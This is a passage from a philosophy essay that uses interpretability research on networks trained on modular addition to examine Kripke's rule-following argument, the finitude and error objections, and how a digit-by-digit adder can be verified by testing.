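Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, reports an even larger gap between the structure in a network's weights and its accuracy on held-out pairs. The networks trained on 30 per cent of the table for addition modulo 97, with 30 per cent of those answers wrong. They got 0.40 per cent of the held-out pairs right, which is worse than guessing. Swaroop measured the frequency of the main wave in each neuron's weights and the position of its peaks, then built a new network from perfect waves with the same frequencies and positions. The rebuilt networks got 95.8 per cent right on average. Swaroop also rebuilt networks trained without wrong answers, at the point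 where they had just memorised their training pairs and still got almost every held-out pair wrong, and this raised their accuracy on held-out pairs to 85 per cent.

Swaroop tested whether the addition came from the rebuilding by applying the same procedure to random weights. The result was no better than guessing, so the trained weights must have supplied most of what was needed. Still, the researcher has to know what to look for. Liu and Lu say that their filter relies on knowing that networks add with waves. Someone without that knowledge would have no reason to keep the waves and discard the rest.

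Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found something similar with ordinary sums written in digits. In *Reason to Rote*, they trained small language models on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5 per cent of them with wrong answers. One model's training set gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. Early in training, the models answered even the mislabelled sums correctly. (Liu and Lu's networks instead learned the wrong answers slightly sooner than the right ones.) Later the models memorised the wrong answers but remained almost perfect on new sums.

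Du and colleagues then read off a model's provisional answer at a middle layer. For the sums with memorised wrong answers, the first digit was correct about half the time and matched the memorised answer only about a tenth of the time. By the last layer, it almost always matched the memorised answer. So the model seems to have worked towards the true sum before replacing it with the memorised answer.

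Given these results, a network that fails on held-out pairs may still have learned something about addition, but it doesn't follow that the network computes addition. Swaroop's networks gave wrong answers to more than 99 per cent of the held-out pairs, and if we go by answers, as a dispositionalist would, the function they computed was highly irregular. To say that they were adding despite these answers, we have to count one part of their weights as the rule and the rest as interference.

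### An exception missing from the training set

A bent version of addition modulo 97, like Blackburn's example, could give 5 for 68 + 57 and agree with ordinary addition modulo 97 everywhere else. If 68 + 57 = 5 is in the training set, a network can memorise it, as Doshi and colleagues' network memorised 1,650 such entries. If the pair is held out, the training sets for bent and ordinary addition are identical, so the network's answer can't depend on which operation the researcher has in mind. A network that has generalised will probably answer 28, and could answer 5 only by luck. A person given the same entries would also have no way to tell which operation the researcher meant.

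Goodman's point about "grue" applies here too. The visible entries fit the bent table as well as the regular one, so they cannot by themselves make 28 the correct answer. It is correct because the researcher chose to test for ordinary addition, and a researcher who had chosen the bent table would have to mark 28 wrong.

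## The circuit for addition modulo 113

Nguyen's transformer multiplies by a method that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) had already found in a small transformer trained on addition. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they worked out the method from the network's weights and internal activity. Unlike a table of answers, a method might also apply to numbers outside the table, so if we know how a network adds, we may be able to tell what it would do with those numbers.

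The table for addition modulo 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a random 30 per cent of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. On average, each number appeared in training about 34 times as the first number and 34 times as the second. The network soon memorised the training pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them its accuracy on the held-out pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

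### Adding by rotation

The network places the numbers from 0 to 112 on several circles of radius 1, with a different step size on each. For a frequency k, going from one number to the next means turning through k/113 of a full circle, so the number a lies at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The embedding of each number a supplies its coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Nanda and colleagues' main network relied on five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

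The layers after the embedding combine the coordinates of the two numbers, using identities from school trigonometry:

> cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
>
> sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The results are the coordinates of the point at the angle w(a + b). Sums above 112 need no special treatment, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

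> cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Here that happens only when c is the sum of a and b modulo 113. The network adds the scores from its five frequencies and outputs the answer with the highest total.

The sum 3 + 4 modulo 5 is small enough to work by hand. With k = 1, each step is a fifth of a circle, or 72°, so 3 lies at 216° and 4 at 288°:

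> cos 216° = −0.809 and sin 216° = −0.588
>
> cos 288° = 0.309 and sin 288° = −0.951
>
> cosine of the sum = (−0.809 × 0.309) − (−0.588 × −0.951) = −0.809
>
> sine of the sum = (−0.588 × 0.309) + (−0.809 × −0.951) = 0.588

These are the coordinates of the point at 144°, which is two steps round the circle, so the answer is 2. The scores for all five candidates, with a second frequency added, are:

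| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score for k = 1** | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| **Score for k = 2** | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| **Total** | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, 2 already scores highest, and adding the second widens its lead from 0.69 to 2.5. Extra frequencies matter more when the modulus is 113. With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.998, so a little noise could reverse their order. If the network's five frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

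### Evidence that the network works this way

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the regular waves in the weights affect the network's answers or are just a by-product of training. They compared the network's scores with the formula, then removed parts of the network to see whether its answers changed.

The network produces 113 scores for each of the 12,769 pairs. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in these scores. When the researchers replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on held-out pairs fell to about a fifth of its previous value. (Loss is a penalty that grows as the network assigns less probability to the right answer.) In 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variation in activity.

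The network needs the five frequencies to add, and it adds slightly better without the rest. Deleting any one of the five from the scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. The researchers also removed the ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, through which the neurons affect the scores. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

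Knowing the frequencies allowed Nanda and colleagues to trace how the method developed during training. The network memorised the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000 it gradually came to rely on the five frequencies, while its loss on held-out pairs hardly changed. That loss fell only after about pass 9,400, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers. Swaroop similarly concludes, from the networks that added correctly once rebuilt from perfect waves, that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present.

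### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Not every network that fills in the table uses this method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call it the Clock and describe a second method, the Pizza, which they found in transformers trained on addition modulo 59. Both methods start by representing numbers as points on circles. The Clock has to multiply the points' coordinates, which a transformer can do with attention. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so it could not vary with the input, the network averaged the two numbers' points instead.

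An ordinary clock face shows why averaging can work. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 11 and 5 all add up to 4 modulo 12, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the line that runs through 2 and 8. Every sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. The trouble comes with numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoints of 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 are all at the centre, although the sums are 8, 10 and 0. The formula for the scores shows the same weakness:

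> Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
>
> Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues tested this by restricting the embeddings to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. This network got only 32.8 per cent of the sums right with one circle but 91.4 per cent with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A network using the Clock got every sum right with three circles.

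So a complete table of right answers does not show which method produced them. But whether two methods count as different may depend on how much detail one considers. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem allows one to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

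Because 113 is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by, a network can use only an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. A neuron tuned to one frequency responds when the answer lies in a certain arc of that frequency's circle. Many candidates lie in that arc, but the arcs for other frequencies contain different ones, and only the right answer fits them all well. McCracken and colleagues found such neurons in the first layer of every type of network they trained, with depths from one to four layers.

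They also prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four randomly chosen frequencies are enough for modulus 113 to give at least a 50% chance that the right answer scores higher than every wrong one by more than a tenth of the maximum score, and twelve are enough for a modulus of one million.

The waves do not depend on held-out pairs either. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simpler network on the whole table for addition modulo 23, and each of its 512 neurons still settled on a single frequency. Each neuron's signal is noisy, but most of the noise cancels when many neurons with evenly spread peaks act together, much as in a majority vote. He, Wang and colleagues also prove that the frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that which one wins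 depends on the neuron's random starting weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, from later in 2026, objects that such theories assume that waves are the right way to describe the weights.

### Numbers above 112

The coordinates cos(2πkn/113) and sin(2πkn/113) are defined for every whole number n, however large. Given the coordinates for any two whole numbers, the method would produce their sum modulo 113. This might suggest that the network has learned a rule with no upper limit, and that the size of its table is incidental.

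The network stores 113 embeddings, each a row of 128 values, rather than this formula, which researchers found by fitting waves to those rows. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes the embedding stage as essentially a memorised mapping from each number to a rotation. The network thus has a lookup part, which finds each number's position on the circles, and a composition part, which combines any two positions. Together they replace a list of 12,769 answers with a list of 113 positions and one way of combining them. The list of positions is much shorter, but it still has no entry for 113 or 114.

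Adding a blank row for 113 before training would not help. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) points out that rows for rare symbols receive delayed updates, and the row for a symbol that never occurs receives none from the training pairs. With Nanda and colleagues' settings, weight decay would also shrink the row by a thousandth at each of 40,000 steps, leaving it close to zero. The new symbol would then be at the centre of every circle and have no angle to add.

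A researcher could instead calculate a row from the formula and insert it after training. For n = 113 the angle is a whole number of turns, so the new row would match the row for 0, apart from small irregularities that the formula leaves out. Likewise, the row for 114 would match the row for 1. The network would then answer 6 to 114 + 5, which is right modulo 113, but only because the researcher had already reduced 114 to 1 in calculating the row. The composition part would be repeating 1 + 5, a sum from the table.

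The existing rows do not single out the formula either. Consider a quus-like formula that gives the usual coordinates for every n up to 112 and the coordinates of 5 for every n from 113 upwards. It fits the 113 rows exactly as well, and a researcher who used it to calculate the row for 114 would get a network that answers 10 to 114 + 5. As with other finite machines that people describe by infinite functions, the choice between the two formulas lies with whoever gives the description. (Even the cosine is an approximation. In Swaroop's networks the input weights came closer to square waves, which jump between two values.)

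Inserting a row for ½ would be a better experiment, because its position on the circles lies between existing ones. An output of 1 for ½ + ½ would be evidence that the composition part can combine angles it never received in training. Failure would suggest that training had fitted that part only to the 113 existing positions. Neither result would show that the network could place a new number on the circles without being given its position.

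Kripke's example, 68 + 57, is in this table because both numbers are below 113. The correct answer here is 12, which is 125 modulo 113. A version of quus cut off at 57 would give 5, but nothing in the rotation method changes at 57. Plus gives 125, for which the network has no output symbol. If we added one and calculated its output weights from the same formula, it would get the same score as the symbol for 12 on every sum. So even the most natural extension of the method to all whole numbers gives addition modulo 113, which differs from plus whenever a sum exceeds 112.

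### Handwritten letters instead of tokens

The lookup part need not be a list of rows. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model, a type of network that generates an image by removing noise in stages. The handwritten letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. Given images of two letters, the model had to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23. For example, given B (1) and C (2), it should draw D (3).

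With one fixed image per letter, the task was much like the token version. The model grokked, and its internal activity showed the same trigonometric identities at four frequencies. The researchers then used 256 different images of each letter. Their original design failed, even when they made it wider, but it succeeded once they added a layer before the attention mechanism. This layer sorted the images into clusters by letter, so the lookup part of this model recognises handwriting and comes before the part that adds.

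This model could at least receive an input from outside its training set, such as a new person's handwritten A. But the experiment took its images from a fixed pool of 23 × 256 = 5,888, which makes about 35 million possible pairs of images. The test used 5,819 of these, eleven for each of the 529 pairs of letters, and the model drew the right letter in 94 to 95 per cent of cases. By that description, the test included both held-out letter pairs and those in the training set, which contained 90 per cent of all letter pairs. The score is therefore mainly evidence that the model can handle new combinations of images.

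The images all stand for the same 23 numbers, however many there are. An X, the first letter after W, would be like the unseen symbols in the 97-by-97 table, because its shape doesn't indicate which number it stands for.

### Whether the circuit understands addition

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use the circuit as their main example of principled understanding, which they think a network has when it stops relying on memorised cases and carries out a procedure that gives the right output for a whole class of inputs. They start from the idea, common in recent work on knowledge, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect. The circuit brings thousands of sums under one principle and relies on geometric facts. It also takes less storage than the list it replaces and works for pairs that were not in training.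 Millière and Buckner use the same circuit to argue against the view that language models are like giant lookup tables.

Beckmann and Queloz write that the circuit gives the correct answer "for all possible inputs". This is roughly true, but there are only 12,769 possible inputs, and Nanda and colleagues checked them all. The evidence about the mechanism is also limited to the addition table, since the researchers measured the fit of the formula and the effects of the deletions on pairs from the table. Beckmann and Queloz are more careful about another example, a network that tracks the board in Othello. They warn against extrapolating from it, partly because the game is a closed system with finitely many states. They do not repeat the warning for the addition table, which is also closed and far smaller.

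This objection limits the claim without refuting it. People can understand finite things, such as the rules of noughts and crosses, and a principle that links 12,769 facts is still a principle. If understanding consists in getting answers from a common structure instead of storing them one by one, the deletions are good evidence that the network has some understanding. It would then understand how 113 positions on a circle combine. That is less than understanding addition, which also involves knowing that every number has a successor.

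Beckmann and Queloz call this understanding crystallized because it stays fixed once training ends. A person who understands clock arithmetic can switch to a clock with one more hour as soon as someone explains the change. Switching Nanda and colleagues' network from modulus 113 to modulus 114 would require adding a row and moving nearly all the existing ones, because each step round the circle would have to be a multiple of 1/114 of a turn instead of 1/113.

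## Kripke's calculating machine and the functions it might compute

One answer to the sceptic that Kripke considers and rejects in the 1982 book is that a person means plus by being a machine whose workings embody addition. A long footnote extends the point to functionalism, the view that mental states are like the states of a running program. Kripke said more in lectures in 1984, but these had still not appeared in print in 2018. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reports the argument from a transcript of the lecture that Kripke gave in Austria. Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, gives a longer account, also based on recordings of other talks. Burgess is the easier guide to Kripke's own views, because Buechner's chapter separates Kripke's claims from Buechner's only in direct quotations, as Buechner (2018) acknowledges in *Does Kripke's Argument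 Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*

Functionalism is attractive because one program can run on very different machines. A mechanical adder carries a one by turning a gear and an electronic adder does it by sending a pulse, so carrying a one can't be the same thing as turning a gear. Functionalists make a similar argument about thoughts and brains. Kripke asks what makes it true that a physical machine is running a program for one function rather than another.

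### Multiplication and nultiplication

If a machine multiplies only when it gives the product for every pair of numbers, then no physical machine multiplies, because its storage is limited and some numbers are too long for it. Limited storage is less of an obstacle to addition, where a machine working through the columns has to remember only the carry. Kripke spent part of the lecture on this difference. We could say instead that the machine carries out an abstract program with unlimited storage, but physical machines carry out such programs imperfectly, since they occasionally give wrong answers and eventually break down.

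Burgess uses a rival function called nultiplication:

> x nultiplied by y = x × y, if x and y are both less than N
>
> x nultiplied by y = 0, otherwise

Here N is a power of ten greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe, which is usually estimated at about 10^80. Machines can still compute with some numbers that large. For example, 10^100 qualifies, but it has only 101 digits, and ordinary software multiplies longer numbers than that. If N had more *digits* than there are particles, every product that a machine will ever compute would fit nultiplication as well as multiplication.

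The natural response is that the machine would have given the product if it hadn't malfunctioned. Burgess considers Kripke's answer to this the most crucial point in the lecture. To malfunction is to fail to do what one should, and what a machine should do depends on which program it is running. So "this machine is malfunctioning" is incomplete, much as "this machine is larger" is, until we add "as an implementation of a certain program". Burgess grants that the complete statement may well describe a physical fact. A machine that outputs 0 for two numbers above N is malfunctioning as a multiplier and working properly as a nultiplier, but neither fact determines which of the two it is.

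Buechner describes the same difficulty as circular. To find out which function a machine computes, we have to idealise its behaviour by ignoring its breakdowns. But to know which events are breakdowns, we must already know which function it computes.

A reader commenting on Feser's *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012), a philosopher's blog post about the argument, objects that a machine's answers may be ambiguous but its logic gates are not. An engineer who found a calculator on an alien planet could open it and see whether it adds or quadds. This is partly right. A circuit for the original quus would need parts that compare each number with 57, which the engineer could look for. The engineer could also work out when the calculator runs out of digits, but not whether that is a fault. Even the gates can be read in more than one way. If a gate's output is at high voltage whenever at least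 one input is, the gate computes "or" when high voltage stands for 1 and "and" when it stands for 0.

We rarely notice the problem because designers build calculators to do something in particular. Kripke imagines a machine that fell from the sky, and thinks a functionalist has to treat the brain the same way, since no human designed it. Burgess follows the argument this far, but does not see how it would work against versions of functionalism that define mental states by their causes and effects rather than by a program.

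### Stabler's wire

The computer scientist Edward Stabler heard one of Kripke's talks and published a reply, *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987). He argues that a small addition to the usual account of computation avoids the circle. His example is a wire that carries voltage pulses from one end to the other, so if three pulses go in, three come out. Stabler holds that, for every natural number, the wire computes the identity function, which returns whatever number it receives.

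Ramos-Díaz (2026) quotes the two-part definition behind this claim in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?* First, it must be possible to read the system's physical states as the function's inputs and outputs. For the wire, n pulses stand for the number n. Second, physical laws must guarantee that, in certain circumstances, the system would go from the states for any input to the states for the right output if it operated normally for long enough.

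The definition requires only that the laws of physics determine what the wire would do if it kept working, so it doesn't matter that no real wire will last for 10^100 pulses. This resembles Blackburn's point about the glass on Alpha Centauri. Boghossian's objection about enormous brains has less force here because a wire passes on its pulses one at a time without storing them, so a longer sequence needs more time but not more wire.

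### Quidentity

Ramos-Díaz imagines a wire that can pass at most 10 pulses in a sequence. If more go in, nothing comes out. The wire then fits another function just as well:

> quidentity of n = n, if n is at most 10
>
> quidentity of n = 0, otherwise

(Ramos-Díaz's formula has "less than 10", which doesn't quite match a wire that passes 10 pulses.) On this reading, silence is the right response to 11 pulses, since the absence of pulses stands for 0. People on another planet who regard quidentity as the ordinary function could examine the wire and judge it excellent. We would call it a very limited device for computing identity, though neither they nor we would be wrong about any physical fact.

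Stabler can say that the wire would pass 11 pulses if it were operating normally. Ramos-Díaz, following Buechner, answers that this assumes the point in dispute. If the wire is a quidentity device, its normal operation includes falling silent at 11, and passing all 11 would be a fault. "Normal" can mean either behaving as physical laws lead us to expect or giving the right answers for a particular function. Stabler is entitled only to the first sense, but Ramos-Díaz thinks Stabler's conclusion needs the second.

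Each side seems to be partly right. Suppose that the wire overheats after 10 pulses and cools down between sequences. We can define normal operation as staying below a certain temperature, without mentioning any function. As a matter of physics, the same wire would pass 11 pulses in a cold enough room, so Stabler's condition need not be circular. But we could just as well define normal operation as working at ordinary room temperature, and then the laws guarantee that the wire will not pass an 11th pulse. The wire computes identity under the first definition and quidentity under the second, and physics does not determine which definition is right for it.

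The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar exchange about people. The philosopher Jared Warren proposes that Jones means addition if Jones reliably gives the sum in normal situations, meaning when Jones is clear-headed. The reply is that a clear-headed Jones could mean some quus-like function and be answering wrongly. To exclude that, "normal" would have to be defined partly by what Jones means.

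Quidentity is a less convincing rival if the wire fails from accumulated use. Ramos-Díaz mentions both heat and the decay of copper as possible causes of failure, but they have different effects. If the copper wears out after 10 pulses in total, a wire that has already passed three sequences of 3 will pass only one pulse of the next sequence. The quidentity of 3 is always 3, so this wire is a poor quidentity device as well as a poor identity device. A sceptic could devise a rival that takes the wire's past use into account, but it would no longer be a function of n alone.

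### A machine with 12,769 possible inputs

Ramos-Díaz concludes that, whatever rule a machine seems to follow, some incompatible rule fits the physical facts equally well. A network with a closed table is a good test of such a general claim. Nanda and colleagues' network answers all 12,769 pairs in its table. If we restrict the function to those pairs and fix the number each symbol stands for, only addition modulo 113 agrees with the network on every pair. Skaddition differed from addition only where the adder had no disposition to answer. There are no such pairs here, so a rival of that kind would be identical to addition modulo 113, and the finitude objection does not apply.

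The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Kripke as saying that we lack the capacity to encode each case of the addition table separately in the brain. That is true of plus, but someone who took five seconds over each entry could write out the whole table for modulus 113 in about 18 hours. James Ross's *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* goes further and denies that a function such as squaring can consist in an array of inputs and outputs, because squaring covers every relevant case, including numbers too long for anyone to process, which a closed table does not contain.

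A finite table isn't enough to remove the objection. As Ramos-Díaz points out, the argument works for any function with a bound that no physical system could reach within the lifetime of the universe. Addition modulo a number with more digits than there are particles has a finite table, but most of its inputs are too long for any machine to read. The finitude objection depends on whether the machine has a disposition for each input, which doesn't require anyone to be able to go through the whole table. Many computer processors add numbers of up to 64 binary digits. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 pairs of these, far too many to test, yet a processor can answer any one of them almost instantly.

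Strictly speaking, such a processor computes addition modulo 2^64 rather than plus. As a commenter on Feser's post points out, adding 1 enough times brings it back to where it started. Programmers who want plus call this overflow and treat it as an error, but the same electrical event gives the right answer for programmers who want addition modulo 2^64.

The finitude objection applies again if we describe the network's table as a fragment of addition modulo 113 on all whole numbers. The network's 113 embeddings do not determine an answer to 114 + 5, so a rival function that gives 5 whenever either number is above 112 fits the network equally well. Describing the network as a limited device for plus is worse, because its answers differ from plus in the 6,328 entries where the sum is above 112.

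But we don't have to use the larger description. Both functions on all whole numbers include the 12,769 entries, so we can say that the network computes the closed function without choosing between them. We can do the same for the wire, which returns n for every n up to 10 whether we prefer identity or quidentity. In a note, Ramos-Díaz imagines a designer who wants only a short range like this, and says that the wire's physical make-up is still only part of what makes it adequate. That is fair about adequacy, which depends on what someone wants, but it doesn't follow that the physical facts leave open which outputs go with which inputs once we have fixed what the pulses stand for.

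A sceptic might make the table open-ended by treating the number of uses as a further input. The sceptic could then propose that the network computes a function that matches addition modulo 113 for the first 10^30 uses and gives 5 after that. No machine will last long enough to refute this. However, the network's answer depends only on the two input symbols and a fixed set of weights, and it keeps no count of its uses. It could start answering 5 only if something physical changed, such as a weight or a circuit. We would then have to decide whether the change was a breakdown, which is a question about error rather than finitude.

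### One wrong answer

Suppose another network gives the right sum modulo 113 for 12,768 pairs but answers 5 to 68 + 57, where the sum is 12. We can say that it adds modulo 113 and makes one mistake, or that it computes, without any mistake, a bent function that gives 5 for this pair and the sum for every other. Both descriptions fit, and we already know all of the network's answers, so there are none left to predict.

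If the function a network computes is whatever it is disposed to answer, then a network that gives quus-like answers is computing a quus-like function, and no network can ever make a mistake. Kripke's error objection therefore applies fully to a closed table.

Most people would still say that the network adds and has one entry wrong. One defense of this view is that a machine computes the simplest function that its answers approximate. According to Burgess, Kripke replied that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that a human measure would itself need interpreting. The philosopher David Lewis looked for a measure that doesn't depend on people. He held that some properties are more natural than others, and that adding is more natural than quadding because quadding combines two different procedures. Burgess compares natural properties to the planes along which a crystal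 tends to split, but he finds Lewis's claim about adding and quadding not credible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian sees no notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions.

For a closed table we could measure simplicity precisely, for instance by the length of the shortest program that prints the table in a chosen programming language. Addition modulo 113 would almost certainly need a shorter program than its quus-like rival. We would then have to decide how much simpler a rule must be to justify one wrong entry, or a thousand. Subtraction alone is simpler than Power and colleagues' rule of dividing by odd numbers and subtracting even ones, but nobody would say that their network was subtracting and got most of the odd columns wrong. As exceptions increase from one to several thousand, they look less like mistakes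 and more like part of the rule, and it is hard to see what physical fact could fix the boundary.

Knowing what caused the answer 5 doesn't tell us whether it is wrong unless we already have a standard for the right answer. If the stored weights yield 12 but a damaged memory chip alters one of them, other computers running the same weights will answer 12, and we can call the 5 a hardware fault. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) would class this as a dysfunction, an artefact's failure to do what it should. If the stored weights themselves yield 5, every working copy will answer 5. *Can't software malfunction?* examines the view that software failures without a hardware fault are always design errors, and finds that it assumes a software engineer has complete control over the machine's behaviour. Nobody has such control over a trained network, since nobody chooses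 its weights one by one. We treat the stored weights as the standard when we blame the chip, and addition as the standard when we blame the weights, but we still need a reason to adopt either.

### The researcher's intention

Kripke accepts that the designer's intentions determine what counts as a mistake by a machine. Nanda and colleagues wanted their network to add modulo 113, so an answer of 5 to 68 + 57 would have been a mistake. People ordinarily talk about machines this way, and there is nothing wrong with it.

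The standard for what counts as a mistake is not a physical feature of the network. Two researchers could run identical weights, one wanting addition and the other wanting the bent table, and only one of them would find a mistake. Buechner's 2018 article leaves open which users may stipulate what a computer computes, and what they would have to know to do so.

The sceptic can also ask what makes it true that the researcher intended addition. Ramos-Díaz argues that if the researcher's mind is purely physical, it needs an interpreter just as the machine does, and that interpreter needs another. The regress has to stop somewhere, and Ramos-Díaz concludes that it stops with the human mind, which therefore can't be purely physical. The philosopher Daniel Dennett would reject a premise of this argument because he holds that nothing has its meaning intrinsically, a position Ramos-Díaz considers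 incoherent.

The sceptic has fewer objections available when the addition table is finite. A researcher who wants a machine to compute plus must somehow intend infinitely many answers, but addition modulo 113 has only 12,769, so a researcher can write them all out and intend the network to match the list. The sceptic can still question what the numerals on the list stand for, but can't argue that the researcher's intention doesn't cover very long numbers.

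### The training objective

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a quantity called the training objective. The objective might provide a standard of correctness that depends less on what anyone had in mind. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, it penalised wrong answers only on the training pairs. If 68 + 57 was one of those pairs, with the answer 12, then 5 was an error by that standard, but if the pair was held out, the objective did not favour 12 over 5.

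Feser reports that Buechner makes the same point about natural selection. For any program that selection might have put into the brain, another would have equal survival value, so selection can't have favoured one over the other. The argument is stronger against evolution than against training on a closed table, because no creature's ancestors faced every possible sum, while a researcher can put all 12,769 pairs into the training set, as He and colleagues did with the smaller table for modulus 23. The objective then specifies an answer for every entry.

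Those answers may still not be the ones the researcher wants. If someone types 5 for 68 + 57 by accident, a network that answers 12 is wrong by the objective but right by the researcher's intention. Doshi and colleagues deliberately produced this conflict by randomising some of the training answers. Their network with strong weight decay was wrong by those answers each time it gave the true sum. Including the penalty on large weights in the standard does not help, because a strong enough penalty can favour a network that no longer adds.

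Burgess would object to finding a purpose in such a process. The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines a function as an activity or a purpose, and Burgess thinks that functionalists slide from one to the other. If natural selection produced the heart, we can say that the heart pumps blood but not that it is *for* pumping blood. Similarly, training explains why a network answers 12, but saying that it *should* answer 12 is a further claim.

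Some philosophers think that the right kind of history gives a thing a purpose. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* defends a version of this view, on which a state has content only if it depends on structures that persist for a reason of the right kind. The hard case is Swampman, an exact physical copy of a person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. A file of random numbers could likewise happen to match the weights of the network with one wrong entry. It would give the same 12,769 answers, including 5 for 68 + 57, but it would have no training history, so on this view nothing would make the 5 a mistake. Anyone who accepts that result agrees with Kripke that the weights alone do not determine which answers are wrong.

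## Adding digit by digit with a carry

People who learn to add at school learn what to do with one column of digits and then repeat it in the next column, so they can work out 68 + 57 without having memorised the answer. A machine can add in the same way. Like the networks trained on addition modulo p, it relies on a finite table, but it can add numbers of any length.

### A table with 200 rows

The machine works through two numerals from right to left. At each column it reads two digits, writes one digit of the answer and passes a carry to the next column. The carry is always 0 or 1, since even 9 + 9 with a carry of 1 makes only 19. The machine stores only the carry between columns, so it needs only two states, one for each value. There are 100 possible pairs of digits, and each can occur with either carry, so the digit table has 200 rows.

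The sum 68 + 57 uses three of them:

| Column | Digits | Incoming carry | Digit to write | Carry to pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Units** | 8 and 7 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| **Tens** | 6 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Hundreds** | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The empty hundreds column counts as two 0s, which gives the machine a place to write the last carry. The answer is 125.

The table for addition modulo 113 is more than 60 times as large as the adder's digit table, but each entry gives the result of only one sum. The adder can reuse a row of its table as often as a sum requires. It can also add new numbers, because its ten digits are enough to write every natural number, whereas Nanda and colleagues' network had no symbol for 113.

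We can prove that the adder is right at every length. Suppose that it has dealt with the last k digits of each number. Call the numbers formed by those digits A and B, the number written so far D, and the current carry c. Suppose also that everything is correct up to this point:

> A + B = D + c × 10^k

If the next two digits are a and b, the digit table gives a digit d and a new carry c′ such that a + b + c = d + 10c′. It follows that:

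> (a × 10^k + A) + (b × 10^k + B) = (d × 10^k + D) + c′ × 10^(k+1)

This is the same statement for k + 1 columns. It is true before the first column, when everything is 0, so it is true after every column. Therefore, 200 facts about digits determine the sum of any two numbers.

### When short sums settle long ones

The proof applies only to a machine that follows the digit table. Someone who sees only the machine's answers has to test whether it does. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) studies this kind of testing for Mealy machines. A Mealy machine has a finite number of states, including a starting state. Its current state and the next input symbol determine its output and next state. The adder is a Mealy machine whose input symbols are pairs of digits.

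A theorem about these machines goes back to work by Edward Moore in the 1950s:

If two machines with m and n states give the same outputs for every input of up to m + n − 1 symbols, they give the same outputs for every input.

We can see why by sorting the states of both machines together into groups. All the states start in one group. Round 1 separates any states that give different outputs for some symbol. Each later round separates any states that some symbol sends to different groups. After k rounds, two states are in the same group only if they give the same outputs for every input of up to k symbols.

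Each round after the first depends only on the groups that the previous round left, so once a round separates nothing, no later round will. The m + n states start in one group and can form at most m + n groups, so at most m + n − 1 rounds can separate anything. If the two starting states are still together after that many rounds, they will stay together, and the machines agree on every input.

Suppose we know that a machine has at most two states. By the theorem, it computes addition for numbers of any length if it agrees with the adder on every input of up to three columns. There are a million three-column inputs, one for each pair of numbers from 0 to 999.

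200 sums are enough, one for each row. The sum 8 + 7 = 15 tests the row for 8 and 7 with no incoming carry, and the 1 in the answer confirms that the machine carried. To test a row with an incoming carry, we put 5 and 5 in the units column, so 65 + 55 = 120 tests the row for 6 and 5. These tests follow a general recipe called the W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow discovered independently. Each extra state we allow for multiplies the number of tests by 100.

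### Rivals with more states

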